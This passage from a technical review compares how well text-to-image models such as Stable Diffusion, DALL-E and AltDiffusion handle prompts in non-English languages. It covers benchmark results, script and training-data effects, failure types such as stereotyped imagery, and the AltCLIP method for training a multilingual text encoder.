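| French | 22.25 | 25.08 | 23.47 |
| Italian | 20.34 | 23.48 | 22.05 |
| Danish | 15.91 | 19.37 | 19.19 |
| Romanian | 15.39 | 18.97 | 17.74 |
| Arabic | 6.39 | 6.75 | 4.91 |
| Hindi | 5.75 | 7.35 | 6.22 |

The languages fall into three pairs, which rank in the same order for all three models. Gheorghe and colleagues also scored the pictures with three programs that predict which pictures people prefer. The pairs rank in the same order on those scores, although Danish sometimes swaps places with Romanian, and Arabic with Hindi.

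Stable Diffusion 3.5 improved on version 1.5 mainly in the four non-English languages that use the Latin alphabet. The loss fell from 4.8 points to 2.0 for French and from 11.2 to 7.7 for Danish, but only from 21.3 to 19.7 for Hindi.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-Sigma, the researchers converted the Arabic and Hindi prompts into Latin letters with a program called uroman, probably because T5's vocabulary lacks those languages' scripts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 received the prompts in their original scripts. Arabic and Hindi scored very low in both forms, but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the script.

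The token limit may have hurt the Hindi prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their median length is 11 words, and CLIP probably fits only about ten Hindi words, so perhaps half of the prompts were cut off. Truncation can't account for most of the gap, because a model that interpreted the first ten words correctly would still draw much of the scene.

The languages rank in the same order when CLIP searches for existing photographs. Gheorghe and colleagues used a version of CLIP to search COCO's photographs for matches to each prompt, and counted how many of the first ten results were relevant.

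| Language of the search | Relevant photographs among the first ten |
|---|---|
| English | 17.7% |
| French | 6.3% |
| Italian | 3.8% |
| Romanian | 1.5% |
| Danish | 1.3% |
| Arabic | 0.1% |
| Hindi | 0.0% |

The text encoder, rather than the image-generating network, therefore probably determines how the languages rank in the picture scores. The search results also suggest that French does less well than its CLIPScore implies. A French prompt gets a CLIPScore 82 percent as high as an English one, but searching with it finds only about a third as many relevant photographs. If the prompt describes three lambs in a pen, a picture of any sheep can earn most of the CLIPScore, but a search has to distinguish those lambs from all the other sheep in the collection.

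The comparison may slightly favour English in Stable Diffusion 1.5, because that model uses the text encoder from ViT-L/14, the CLIP version that scored the pictures. For an English prompt, the same encoder processes the same caption both to guide the drawing and to score the result. This may be why Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the three models, has the highest English CLIPScore, which surprised Gheorghe and colleagues. The preference scores rank it last of the three in English.

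### Nine older models in seven languages

Saxon and Wang published the first broad comparison of this kind in 2023. Their test shares only English with PaMuk-Bench and uses single nouns instead of captions. The table gives each model's average cross-consistency (Xc). The source language is English for every model except CogView 2, which uses Chinese.

| Model | English | Spanish | German | Indonesian | Japanese | Chinese | Hebrew |
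|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E Mega | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| DALL-E Mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
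| DALL-E 2 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| AltDiffusion | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| CogView 2 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Spanish scores closest to English, followed by German. Indonesian and Japanese tie for third, and Chinese and Hebrew come last. DALL-E Mega has the sharpest divide between scripts. Its lowest score for a language written in Latin letters is 0.51, and its highest for any other language is 0.32.

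CogView 2 was trained on Chinese captions, and it draws best from Chinese. English has the lowest score of the seven languages. The choice of reference pictures favours Chinese here, just as it favours English in the other rows, but Chinese also leads on Wc, which compares every picture with the English word. Chinese has a Wc of 25, while the other six languages, including English, have 20 or 21. English therefore has no built-in advantage, and it leads in the other models because their developers trained them mostly on English.

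CogView 2 supports neither Spanish nor German, yet Spanish scores 0.03 higher, so a difference between languages probably has to be larger than that to mean anything. Spanish scores higher than German in all nine models, so some of its lead may come from the word lists or the scoring method rather than from how well the models handle the languages.

Between versions 1.1 and 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, the English score stayed at 0.69 while the scores for all six other languages fell. Spanish, German and Chinese each lost 0.06, Indonesian 0.05, Hebrew 0.04 and Japanese 0.03. CompVis kept the same text encoder, so a Spanish word produced the same vectors in all three versions. Saxon and Wang don't discuss the fall, but further training on mostly English captions may have made the denoising network more specialised in the vectors that English produces.

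However, over the same period Wc stayed the same in five of the six languages and rose by one point in Chinese. The later pictures matched the English words about as well as the earlier ones did, but looked less like the pictures from English prompts. A change of style in the English pictures could have caused the drop in similarity without any loss of concepts.

### Thirty sets of prompts from South Asia

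Hindi is the only Indian language in PaMuk-Bench. In *Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages*, Mittal, Sudan and colleagues (2024) tested 27 Indic languages, written in ten scripts. They count 30 because three of the languages appear twice, in two different scripts.

The IndicTTI test uses 1,000 COCO captions, all translated by machine. An existing collection supplied the translations for 24 of the 30 languages, and the program IndicTrans2 produced the other six. Sixty-five speakers of the languages rated the translations of 40 prompts on a five-point scale. They found most translations equivalent or close to the English, but scored some below 3 in Sinhala and in Kashmiri and Sindhi written in Devanagari.

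BLIP-2, another AI model, writes an English caption for each picture. A text encoder then compares this caption with the original English one, and the picture's score is their cosine similarity multiplied by 100. If a Hindi prompt for a swan produces men in turbans, BLIP-2 will describe the men, and the two captions will have little in common.

Midjourney and DALL-E 3 charge for each picture, so the researchers gave Midjourney only 200 prompts and DALL-E 3 only 50. The main results use the 40 prompts that all four systems received, with four pictures per prompt.

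| System | English | Hindi | Average of the 30 | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64.53 | 7.35 | 7.89 | 56.64 |
| Midjourney | 64.31 | 11.31 | 12.15 | 52.16 |
| AltDiffusion | 58.16 | 16.79 | 16.00 | 42.16 |
| DALL-E 3 | 65.70 | 64.16 | 52.08 | 13.62 |

The AltDiffusion in this table was trained only on English and Chinese. Saxon and Wang tested the nine-language version, which Mittal and colleagues report separately. That version scored 29.78 in Hindi and averaged about 24 over the 30 sets of prompts, although none of its nine languages is Indic.

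Forty prompts are enough to show a drop of 50 points, but not to rank languages that a model can't process. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored between 6 and 12 in all 30 languages. In Santali, which has about 7 million native speakers and its own script, it scored 10.51, ahead of Hindi. DALL-E 3, which draws nearly as well from Hindi as from English, got its lowest score in Santali. Stable Diffusion's small lead in Santali is therefore not evidence of how well it handles the language. On all 1,000 prompts, its Hindi score was similarly low, at 8.64, compared with 67.97 in English.

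DALL-E 3 is the only one of the four models whose scores differ clearly between languages. It scored above 45 in 26 of the 30 sets of prompts. The exceptions were Santali (10.93), Manipuri in the Meitei script (about 11), Bodo (28.87) and Manipuri in the Bengali script (35.24). The cosine similarity between its pictures and the original English captions was 33.06 for English prompts, but only 2.09 for Santali and 1.52 for Meitei-script Manipuri, so the pictures for those two were almost unrelated to the prompts.

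### Does the script predict the loss?

Every language written in Latin letters did better than Arabic and Hindi in PaMuk-Bench. Saxon and Wang also found that scores for individual concepts correlated more strongly between languages that share a script, such as Spanish and German, than between Spanish and Japanese. Gheorghe and colleagues think French and Italian did well probably because of their alphabet and their similarity to English.

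Differences in alphabet can't fully explain the losses. Danish and Romanian use the Latin alphabet, as French does, but in Stable Diffusion 1.5 they lost more than twice as much as French. Arabic and Hindi stayed far below every other language even after being converted into Latin letters.

The three languages that appear twice in IndicTTI allow a closer comparison, because the language stays the same while the script changes. These are DALL-E 3's scores on all of its 50 prompts:

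| Language | Script | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Manipuri | Bengali | 33.95 |
| Manipuri | Meitei | 11.43 |
| Kashmiri | Devanagari | 55.28 |
| Kashmiri | Arabic | 49.36 |
| Sindhi | Devanagari | 56.98 |
| Sindhi | Arabic | 42.30 |

Script clearly makes a difference, at least for Manipuri and Sindhi. Sindhi scores higher in Devanagari even though raters found fault with some of the Devanagari prompts, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the gap. A better explanation is that DALL-E 3 handles Hindi well, and Hindi is also written in Devanagari. Sindhi and Kashmiri are related to Hindi, and the words they share with it are easier to recognise in the same script.

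Bodo and Dogri both use the Devanagari script and have fewer than 3 million native speakers each, and IndicTrans2 translated the prompts for both. Dogri, which is related to Hindi, scored 60.28 on the same 50 prompts, while Bodo, which belongs to the same family as Tibetan, scored 26.19. Sharing a script with a language the model handles well seems to help mainly when the two languages also share words.

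### Does closeness to English predict it?

How closely a language is related to English is a poor guide to how much it loses. Danish is a Germanic language like English, but French and Italian, which are Romance languages, scored much higher in all three PaMuk-Bench models. Hindi, a distant relative of English, scored about as low as Arabic, which is unrelated to English.

Shared spelling fits the results better. English took much of its vocabulary from French and Latin, so a French caption often contains words that an English-trained encoder can recognise. Indonesian isn't related to English, but it has borrowed some of the same words. One of the Indonesian words that Stable Diffusion 2 draws correctly is "gitar" (guitar).

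CLIP recognizes few words in other languages beyond those that are identical in English. *Babel-ImageNet* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2023) tested CLIP models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The model has to choose the right category name for each photograph, with the names translated into 100 languages. The test leaves out any translation that matches an English name for the same category, because a model would recognize it from English. The paper groups the languages by how many categories had a usable name in BabelNet, a rough measure of how much written material exists in each language. The table shows the percentage of photographs that two models of similar design classified correctly.

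| Languages | Categories with a name | OpenAI's CLIP | Multilingual OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 63.35 | 62.32 |
| 16 languages | 668 to 1,000 | 9.23 | 39.52 |
| 35 languages | 334 to 667 | 5.02 | 30.86 |
| 32 languages | 101 to 333 | 3.79 | 18.29 |
| 17 languages | 100 or fewer | 4.28 | 12.00 |

Even in the 16 best-documented languages, OpenAI's CLIP was right less than a tenth of the time. The scores in the bottom rows are also inflated, because guessing correctly among 100 categories is easier than among 1,000.

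### Does the amount of training data predict it?

The two CLIP models in the table did equally well in English, but OpenCLIP did far better in every other group. It was trained on all of LAION-5B, which has captions in more than 100 languages. The captions don't explain all of the improvement, because OpenCLIP's text encoder started out as XLM-R, a language model trained on text in over 90 languages. OpenCLIP's accuracy still fell step by step as the amount of written material shrank.

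Training data can also matter more than a language's script. AltDiffusion's nine languages include Chinese and Japanese but not German, according to Mittal and colleagues and to the table of models in Saxon and Wang's paper (though the paper's text includes German). German scored far higher than Chinese and Japanese in Stable Diffusion 2, which Saxon and Wang give as AltDiffusion's starting point, but in AltDiffusion it scores 0.49 and they both score 0.55. Similarly, DALL-E 2, whose training data OpenAI did not restrict by language, scores no lower in Chinese and Japanese than in Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet.

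Sharing a script with the training language does not always help. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, but CogView 2 scores 0.40 in Japanese, no better than in Spanish or Indonesian.

Newer systems have largely closed the gap for Chinese. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) found that FLUX.1 did badly with Chinese prompts, and that FLUX.1, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 were weak in Japanese, possibly because their text encoders supported only English. By mid-2026, Chinese prompts still scored lower than English ones in every model in *WeGenBench* (2026), but by only 0.4 to 5.0 points on average. Hindi has not caught up to the same extent. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested three recent open-weight models: HiDream-O1-Image, FLUX.2-dev and ideogram-4. In preliminary tests, these followed Hindi and Thai prompts less reliably than English and Chinese ones, so the full study used only English and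 Chinese for them.

The models and their training data have changed since 2022, while the Chinese script and the language's distance from English have not. Some recent systems also rewrite a prompt before generating the image, so their scores don't depend on the text encoder alone.

The amount of written material in a language predicts its score much better than the number of people who speak it. Hindi has about 528 million native speakers in the figures Mittal and colleagues use, and Danish has around 6 million, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored nearly three times as high in Danish. On the 50 prompts it was tested on, DALL-E 3 scored 52.88 in Sanskrit, which has only about 20,000 native speakers but a vast literature, and 10.75 in Santali.

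### Why the three explanations are hard to separate

Comparisons between models support training data best of the three explanations, because changing the training languages changes which prompts work. Within a single English-trained model, the three are much harder to tell apart. PaMuk-Bench has only six languages besides English, and the two that don't use the Latin alphabet also share the fewest recognisable words with English. Those two probably also appear in fewer web captions than French or Italian. Saxon and Wang have the same difficulty with Hebrew, which has the least online material of their seven languages and a script that none of the others uses.

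CLIP's training data are not public, so LAION-5B serves here as a rough substitute. Schuhmann and colleagues found that French made up 7.4 percent of its multilingual part, or about 167 million image-text pairs. The other five PaMuk-Bench languages are not among the top five, so each has less than 6.3 percent. This fits French coming first among the six. But Spanish does better than German in every model that Saxon and Wang tested, even though each has a 6.6 percent share.

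Russian would be a useful test case because it has more captions in LAION-5B than any language except English, but uses a different alphabet. If the amount of data on the web were all that mattered, Russian prompts should do better than French ones. Neither PaMuk-Bench nor CoCo-CroLa includes Russian. Holtermann and colleagues include it, but they measured whether pictures follow the language or the meaning of a prompt, not how many concepts a model can draw.

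A cleaner experiment would train copies of the same text encoder on captions in one language, varying only the number of captions or only their script. None of these studies did this.

### Why the scores can't go into one ranking

The three tests score on different scales, so their results shouldn't be combined into a single list of languages. For example, IndicTTI and PaMuk-Bench both tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 in Hindi, mostly or entirely with COCO captions, but the Hindi score was 21 percent of the English score in PaMuk-Bench and 11 percent in IndicTTI. Neither percentage is the share of pictures that were correct.

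The scores for failed pictures also differ. Saxon and Wang's Wc and PaMuk-Bench's CLIPScore both use CLIP to compare a picture with English text. Hebrew has a Wc of 17 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Arabic has a CLIPScore of 6.39 in version 1.5. These scores can't be used to rank Hebrew above Arabic, because the tests use different versions of CLIP, and one compares pictures with a single noun while the other uses a whole caption. The lowest Xc values also vary by model. They are around 0.24 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.37 in CogView 2.

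The prompts differ in difficulty too. A model can succeed on "a photograph of dog" by interpreting one noun correctly, but a COCO caption may contain several objects, a number and an action. Indonesian might therefore score higher than Danish on one test and lower on the other, even if a model handles both languages equally well. CoCo-CroLa shares no language except English with PaMuk-Bench or IndicTTI, so there is no shared score for converting one scale into another.

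## Which concepts fail, and what is drawn instead

Saxon and Wang looked at the generated pictures in 2023. Some failed words produced a jumble of unrelated things, some consistently produced one wrong thing, and some produced the same scenery as many other words. Average scores rank the languages but don't show these differences.

### Three kinds of failure

Saxon and Wang give an English example of nonspecific output, their term for a jumble of pictures. For "prince", DALL-E 2 drew ordinary portraits, pictures of photographs, toys and dogs. They attribute this to the word being poorly specified and say their automatic method for building the word list let it in. Prince is also a common name for a dog, which may explain the dogs.

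In a specific collision, the model draws a different concept from the one the word names. DALL-E Mini and DALL-E Mega draw people for the Japanese word for "dog" and green landscapes for the Japanese word for "airplane". DALL-E Mini draws dogs when asked for a "big dog" in Spanish or Indonesian, but it draws people when asked in Japanese, a result that Saxon and Wang call offensive. Some collisions are partial. DALL-E 2 draws the wrong concept in only some of its pictures for the Chinese word for "ticket".

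In a generic collision, a model draws the same kind of picture for many different words. DALL-E 2 draws desert or Mediterranean scenery for the Hebrew word for "eye", and other models draw similar scenery for the Hebrew words for "dog" and "face". Saxon and Wang suspect that the training data contained too few Hebrew captions, paired with too narrow a range of pictures.

The formulas for the CoCo-CroLa scores imply a different pattern for each kind:

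| What the model draws | Xc (similarity to the English pictures) | Sc (similarity to each other) | Dt (similarity to pictures for other words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right thing | high | high | low |
| Nonspecific output | low | low | fairly low |
| Specific collision | low | high | low |
| Generic collision | low | high | high |

"Prince" is a special case because its low Xc only means that the English pictures differ from each other. A partial collision lowers Sc, as nonspecific output does, so only the pictures can show which one occurred.

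Hebrew has unusually high Dt scores in many of the nine models, while English, Spanish, German and Indonesian have the lowest. DALL-E Mini and DALL-E Mega also have high Dt scores in Chinese and Japanese. The green landscapes for "airplane" may therefore be partly generic, but two words aren't enough to show whether a model draws landscapes for one Japanese word or for many. CogView 2's pictures for languages other than Chinese are mostly wrong, but they do vary from word to word.

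Generic collisions can also produce correct pictures by accident. CoCo-CroLa's word list includes "hill", "sky" and "field", so a model that draws hillsides for every Hebrew prompt will get "hill" right. Similarly, a model that draws snowy forests for Finnish prompts would appear to have learned the Finnish word for "snow".

### Which words survive

Stable Diffusion 2 draws rabbits from Spanish prompts, snow from Japanese and guitars from Indonesian. Saxon and Wang found these examples by sorting concepts by Xc. They note that when a model has a concept, its pictures of that concept often look alike and show the object in similar settings.

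Nobody has published a breakdown of the results by type of concept, such as animals or household objects. Saxon and Wang's online demo ranks individual concepts for one model and language at a time. Their list has enough concepts to compare some types, with 30 animals, about as many words for people and around 15 body parts. The published examples can't replace such a comparison because they come from the extremes of the rankings and from different languages. For example, Stable Diffusion 2's success with "rabbit" in Spanish doesn't show that it draws animals better than furniture.

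### Why some words work

Shared spelling explains the guitar ("gitar" in Indonesian) but not the rabbit ("conejo" in Spanish) or the snow (雪 in Japanese). Saxon and colleagues' 2024 corrections to the word list are a better test, because the word changes while the concept stays the same. The table shows how much Xc changed with the new word.

| Concept | Old word | New word | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | AltDiffusion (approximate) |
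|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sandwich (Spanish) | emparedado | sándwich | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| flame (Spanish) | llama | flama | -0.04 | -0.13 | 0.04 |
| bird (Spanish) | pájaro | ave | -0.44 | -0.37 | -0.02 |
| girlfriend (Japanese) | ガールフレンド | 彼女 | 0.04 | 0.17 | -0.03 |
| cafeteria (Japanese) | カフェテリア | 食堂 | -0.19 | -0.04 | 0.06 |

The spelling explanation fits "sandwich" but not "flame", which can be translated into Spanish as "llama" or "flama". "Llama" is also the English name of an animal, so an encoder that relied on English spelling should do better with "flama", but both Stable Diffusion models did worse with it. For "bird", "pájaro" worked far better than "ave" despite looking nothing like the English word, so these models seem to have learned it as a Spanish word. "Ave" may have done worse because it is usually short for "avenue" in English captions.

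Loanwords help only if they keep their English spelling. Japanese loanwords are written in katakana, a script for foreign words, so ガールフレンド sounds like "girlfriend" but shares no letters with it. Saxon and colleagues replaced seven such loanwords with other Japanese words, and five of the replacements scored higher in Stable Diffusion 2. The comparison is imperfect because some of the loanwords were mistranslated, but it gives no sign that katakana loanwords have an advantage.

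Rabbits, snow and guitars all have a distinctive look, which could make them easier to learn. Their distinctive look also raises their Xc, which is higher for pictures that vary little. But it can't explain why a model draws a concept correctly from a prompt in one language and not in another. According to Saxon and Wang, AltDiffusion can draw dogs and fire from the Japanese words, while DALL-E Mega and Stable Diffusion can't.

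How often a word appears in captions is a more plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it by counting the captions for each concept in each language. Being very common in English is clearly not enough, since "eye", "face" and "dog" all fail in Hebrew. A few successes suggest that captions in the prompt's own language matter. For example, a different Chinese word for "stingray" raised Xc by about 0.21 in both Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1, although neither handles Chinese well. Some of these gains may be due to chance.

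### Turbans, gods and unrequested people

Hebrew prompts often produce empty landscapes, while prompts in Indian languages often produce people. In 2024, Mittal and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a Punjabi prompt for a swan and got three men in turbans. AltDiffusion drew a couple from the same prompt, with the man in a turban. Both models often drew people, particularly Indian people, when the prompt mentioned none.

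Even when the prompt does ask for a person, the model may draw the wrong one. Midjourney drew stereotypically Indian women for the Hindi version of "a man in a brown jacket". Mittal and colleagues also link several kinds of picture to particular languages and scripts:

- Prompts in the Arabic script often produced burqas and niqabs.
- Sanskrit, the language of many Hindu religious texts, led Stable Diffusion to draw Indian gods.
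- Malayalam prompts often produced elements of South Indian culture.

These are mostly descriptions of what the researchers saw, without counts of how many pictures contained a turban or an unrequested person, but their similarity scores support the general pattern. In Stable Diffusion, AltDiffusion and Midjourney, pictures from different Indian languages resembled each other more than they resembled the English ones. Midjourney's pictures also varied the least from one prompt to another, which is consistent with many generic collisions. Its pictures were especially similar across languages that use the Devanagari script.

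DALL-E 3 usually drew what the prompt described, though it tended to add temples and ghats (steps that lead down to a river). But it failed in Santali, Manipuri and Bodo. To find out why, Mittal and colleagues gave prompts in these languages to ChatGPT, which used DALL-E 3 to make pictures. ChatGPT identified the language or script but apparently didn't understand the text, and it invented a scene from the culture it associated with that language. For Bodo it used Nepali culture, perhaps because Bodo and Nepali are both written in Devanagari. In these tests the error occurred in the language model, before DALL-E 3 drew anything.

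### Actions, counts, colours and positions

Most of the evidence is about nouns. Saxon and Wang suggest that models may also draw some verbs correctly and fail on others, but they had no way to measure this.

*Text to Image Generation* (Reviriego and Merino-Gómez, 2022), an early comparison, tested DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Craiyon (the later name of DALL-E Mini) on five short whole-sentence captions in English, Spanish, Basque and Latin. The captions described scenes such as a green train coming down the tracks, skiers preparing to ski down a mountain and elephants walking in muddy water.

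Spanish worked about as well as English in DALL-E 2 and Craiyon, but Midjourney left out part of what the Spanish captions described. In Basque and Latin, Midjourney's pictures had nothing to do with the text, and Craiyon at best drew some of the things mentioned. The Basque elephant caption contains "elefante" and the Latin one "elephantorum", so one recognisable word was not enough to get an elephant from Midjourney. The researchers judged the pictures by eye and don't report whether colours and actions disappeared more often than objects. They showed only the best picture from each DALL-E 2 and Craiyon set, which makes those two models look more reliable than they were.

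These models draw a person's job less accurately when the prompt describes the work than when it names the job. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024) compared the two kinds of prompt in nine languages. The model MultiFusion drew pilots from the job name in English, Spanish, Italian and French, but its pictures matched the request much less closely when the prompt described the job. Prompts in Japanese and Arabic, languages the model wasn't trained on, produced pictures that didn't match. MultiFusion also typically needed more attempts to produce 100 recognisable faces from descriptions (122) than from job names (109), and four other models showed smaller or similar increases. These figures combine the languages, so they don't show whether descriptions are harder for the models outside English.

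Many of these tasks are hard in English too. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) found that generators built on CLIP confuse who is doing what, attach adjectives to the wrong object and sometimes merge two objects into one. It attributes these errors partly to CLIP's training, which teaches the model to recognise objects much better than the relations between them.

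*NeoBabel* (2025) gives English scores for each skill on GenEval, a test of short prompts about objects. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | One object | Two objects | Counting | Colour | Position | Matching colours to objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
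| NeoBabel | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost never puts an object in the right position, even in English, so testing that skill in Hindi would show almost nothing about the effect of language. NeoBabel's English scores are high enough for a useful comparison, but the NeoBabel paper, which translates GenEval into Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian, reports only overall scores for those languages. NeoBabel's lead over the best competing model was 0.03 in Chinese and up to 0.3 in Hindi and Persian. The overall scores don't show whether the other models left out objects or drew the right objects in the wrong number, colour or place.

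Scores also drop sharply on long descriptions. On a translated test of detailed prompts, the model Janus Pro scored 0.84 in English, 0.68 in French and 0.12 in both Hindi and Persian. In Hindi and Persian, the model seems to miss much more than the finer details, but this test doesn't break down scores by skill either.

### Figurative language

A model can also fail because it recognises a word and draws it literally when it is meant figuratively. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) studied this in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, using prompts that compare one thing to another. One Arabic prompt compares a sunset to wine. The picture has a reddish sky, as it should, but also a glass of wine in the foreground. A Chinese prompt describes snow as pear blossom, and the picture shows real blossom on the branches.

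They tested five systems, among them DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and the much newer GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, on 193 prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. Each system drew one picture per prompt. An AI model, GPT-5.5, then graded every picture from 0 to 3 on four points: whether it shows the real subject, whether it avoids drawing the comparison as an object, whether the scene makes sense, and whether the figurative meaning comes across. The first two points count for 30 percent each and the others for 20 percent each. A picture with full marks except for a 1 on avoiding the comparison gets

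$$100 \times \left(0.30 + 0.30 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.20 + 0.20\right) = 80$$

The picture with the wine glass scored 80. The five systems' averages ranged from 77.4 to 79.3. Only 34 percent of all pictures got full marks for avoiding the comparison, while more than 70 percent did on each of the other three points. To check the grading, 12 people rated 30 of the pictures, and their average scores agreed closely with GPT-5.5's (a correlation of 0.94).

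Arabic and Japanese were harder than the other languages for several systems. Ma and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few captions in these languages. However, the prompts are not translations of each other, so the Arabic and Japanese sentences may themselves be harder. Idioms were consistently difficult, and they make up 10 of the 50 Arabic prompts, 7 of the 49 English ones and 6 of the 50 Japanese ones. The larger share of idioms might explain part of the Arabic result, but idioms can't explain the Japanese one.

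DALL-E 2's score is also surprisingly close to those of systems released years later. In Saxon and Wang's 2023 test, the pictures it drew from Japanese prompts matched the English words much less well than those it drew from English prompts. More than half of the figurative prompts in Ma and colleagues' test were in Japanese or Arabic, yet DALL-E 2 received full marks for showing the real subject in 69 percent of its pictures and never received a zero. Ma and colleagues don't explain this. Either they used a version that handled these languages much better than the one Saxon and Wang tested, or their test is not very sensitive to whether a model understands the language.

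Ma and colleagues reduced the problem by having a language model identify the real subject and the comparison in each prompt, then instruct the generator not to draw the comparison as an object. This raised the average score from 78.7 to 86.6, while a general warning against adding unrelated objects raised it only to 80.0.

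## Multilingual text encoders and fine-tuning

One way to adapt a generator built on CLIP to non-English prompts is to replace its text encoder with a multilingual one. But the denoising network has only learned to generate images from CLIP's vectors, so the new encoder has to produce similar ones. In *AltCLIP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a multilingual encoder to imitate CLIP's, then fitted it to Stable Diffusion to create AltDiffusion.

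### Teaching an encoder to imitate CLIP

The new encoder is XLM-R, the multilingual language model that OpenCLIP also used as a starting point. At first its vectors have no connection to CLIP's or to pictures. Chen and colleagues added a layer that converts its output to the length of a CLIP vector, then trained it on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. CLIP's text encoder turns the English sentence $s_1$ into a vector $T(s_1)$, and XLM-R turns the other sentence $s_2$ into $S(s_2)$. The training reduces the mean squared difference between them:

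$$L = \frac{1}{d}\,\|T(s_1) - S(s_2)\|^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. Suppose CLIP turns "a dog" into (4, 3, 0) and XLM-R turns the Chinese translation into (3, 0, 4). The loss is (1 + 9 + 16) / 3, or about 8.7. If training changes the Chinese vector to (4, 2.5, 0.5), the two vectors are nearly the same and the loss falls to about 0.17.

This stage needs no pictures. The version for English and Chinese used about 36 million translated sentence pairs, mostly machine-translated captions, plus five million human translations. Chen and colleagues also included pairs with English on both sides, so that XLM-R would learn to copy how CLIP encodes English. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs the encoders classified correctly after different kinds of training.

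| Encoder | English category names | Chinese category names |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5 | 1.9 |
| XLM-R, English-English pairs only | 53.8 | 12.8 |
| XLM-R, machine-translated Chinese pairs only | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| XLM-R, both | 51.6 | 41.7 |
| XLM-R, both and the human translations | 74.7 | 58.2 |

Without the English-English pairs, XLM-R did badly in English, even though it was trained to match English vectors. With only those pairs, it did better in Chinese than CLIP, presumably because it already connected some Chinese words with English ones. The human translations helped in both languages, which Chen and colleagues attribute to more varied text.

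They then trained the text encoder on images and captions with CLIP's contrastive method, leaving the image encoder unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, but photo search improved. The right photograph came first for 69.8 percent of Chinese descriptions, up from 63.7 percent.

### Fitting the encoder to Stable Diffusion

The imitation loss matches one summary vector per sentence, while cross-attention uses a vector for every token. XLM-R splits text into tokens differently from CLIP, so most of its token vectors have no exact counterpart in CLIP. This is probably why the denoising network needs some training too. Chen and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained only the parts of cross-attention that turn text vectors into keys and values, which left most of what the network had learned about drawing unchanged.

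The nine-language version covers English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Italian, but not German. Saxon and Wang name Stable Diffusion 2 as the starting model, which makes the multilingual training look more harmful than it was. The table gives their cross-consistency scores (Xc) for both versions.

| Language | In AltDiffusion's training? | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | AltDiffusion |
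|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | yes | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | yes | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Japanese | yes | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| German | no | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Indonesian | no | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Hebrew | no | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

AltDiffusion's Xc is 0.21 higher than Stable Diffusion 2's in Chinese and 0.24 higher in Japanese, but 0.12 lower in English. Compared with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which AltDiffusion started from, its English Xc is only 0.05 lower. Even that difference may not mean it lost concepts, since more varied English pictures also lower Xc, and Wc is 26 for both models.

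AltDiffusion also scored higher than version 1.4 in the three languages outside its training. The gain in Hebrew is probably real, since Wc rose from 17 to 20, and it suggests that some of what XLM-R had already learned about Hebrew carried over. Hebrew is still AltDiffusion's weakest language, however. The German gain is doubtful because Wc stayed at 22.

### Expanding to 18 languages

In *AltDiffusion*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 18 languages, this time including German, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese. They started from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained XLM-R to imitate an OpenCLIP encoder of the type Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses. They then froze the new encoder and trained only the keys and values, on small images from LAION-5B with captions in all 18 languages. Because the pictures from this stage often contained repeated or clashing elements, they next trained the whole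 denoising network on larger and more attractive images. Training the generator took about 19 days on 64 high-end graphics processors.

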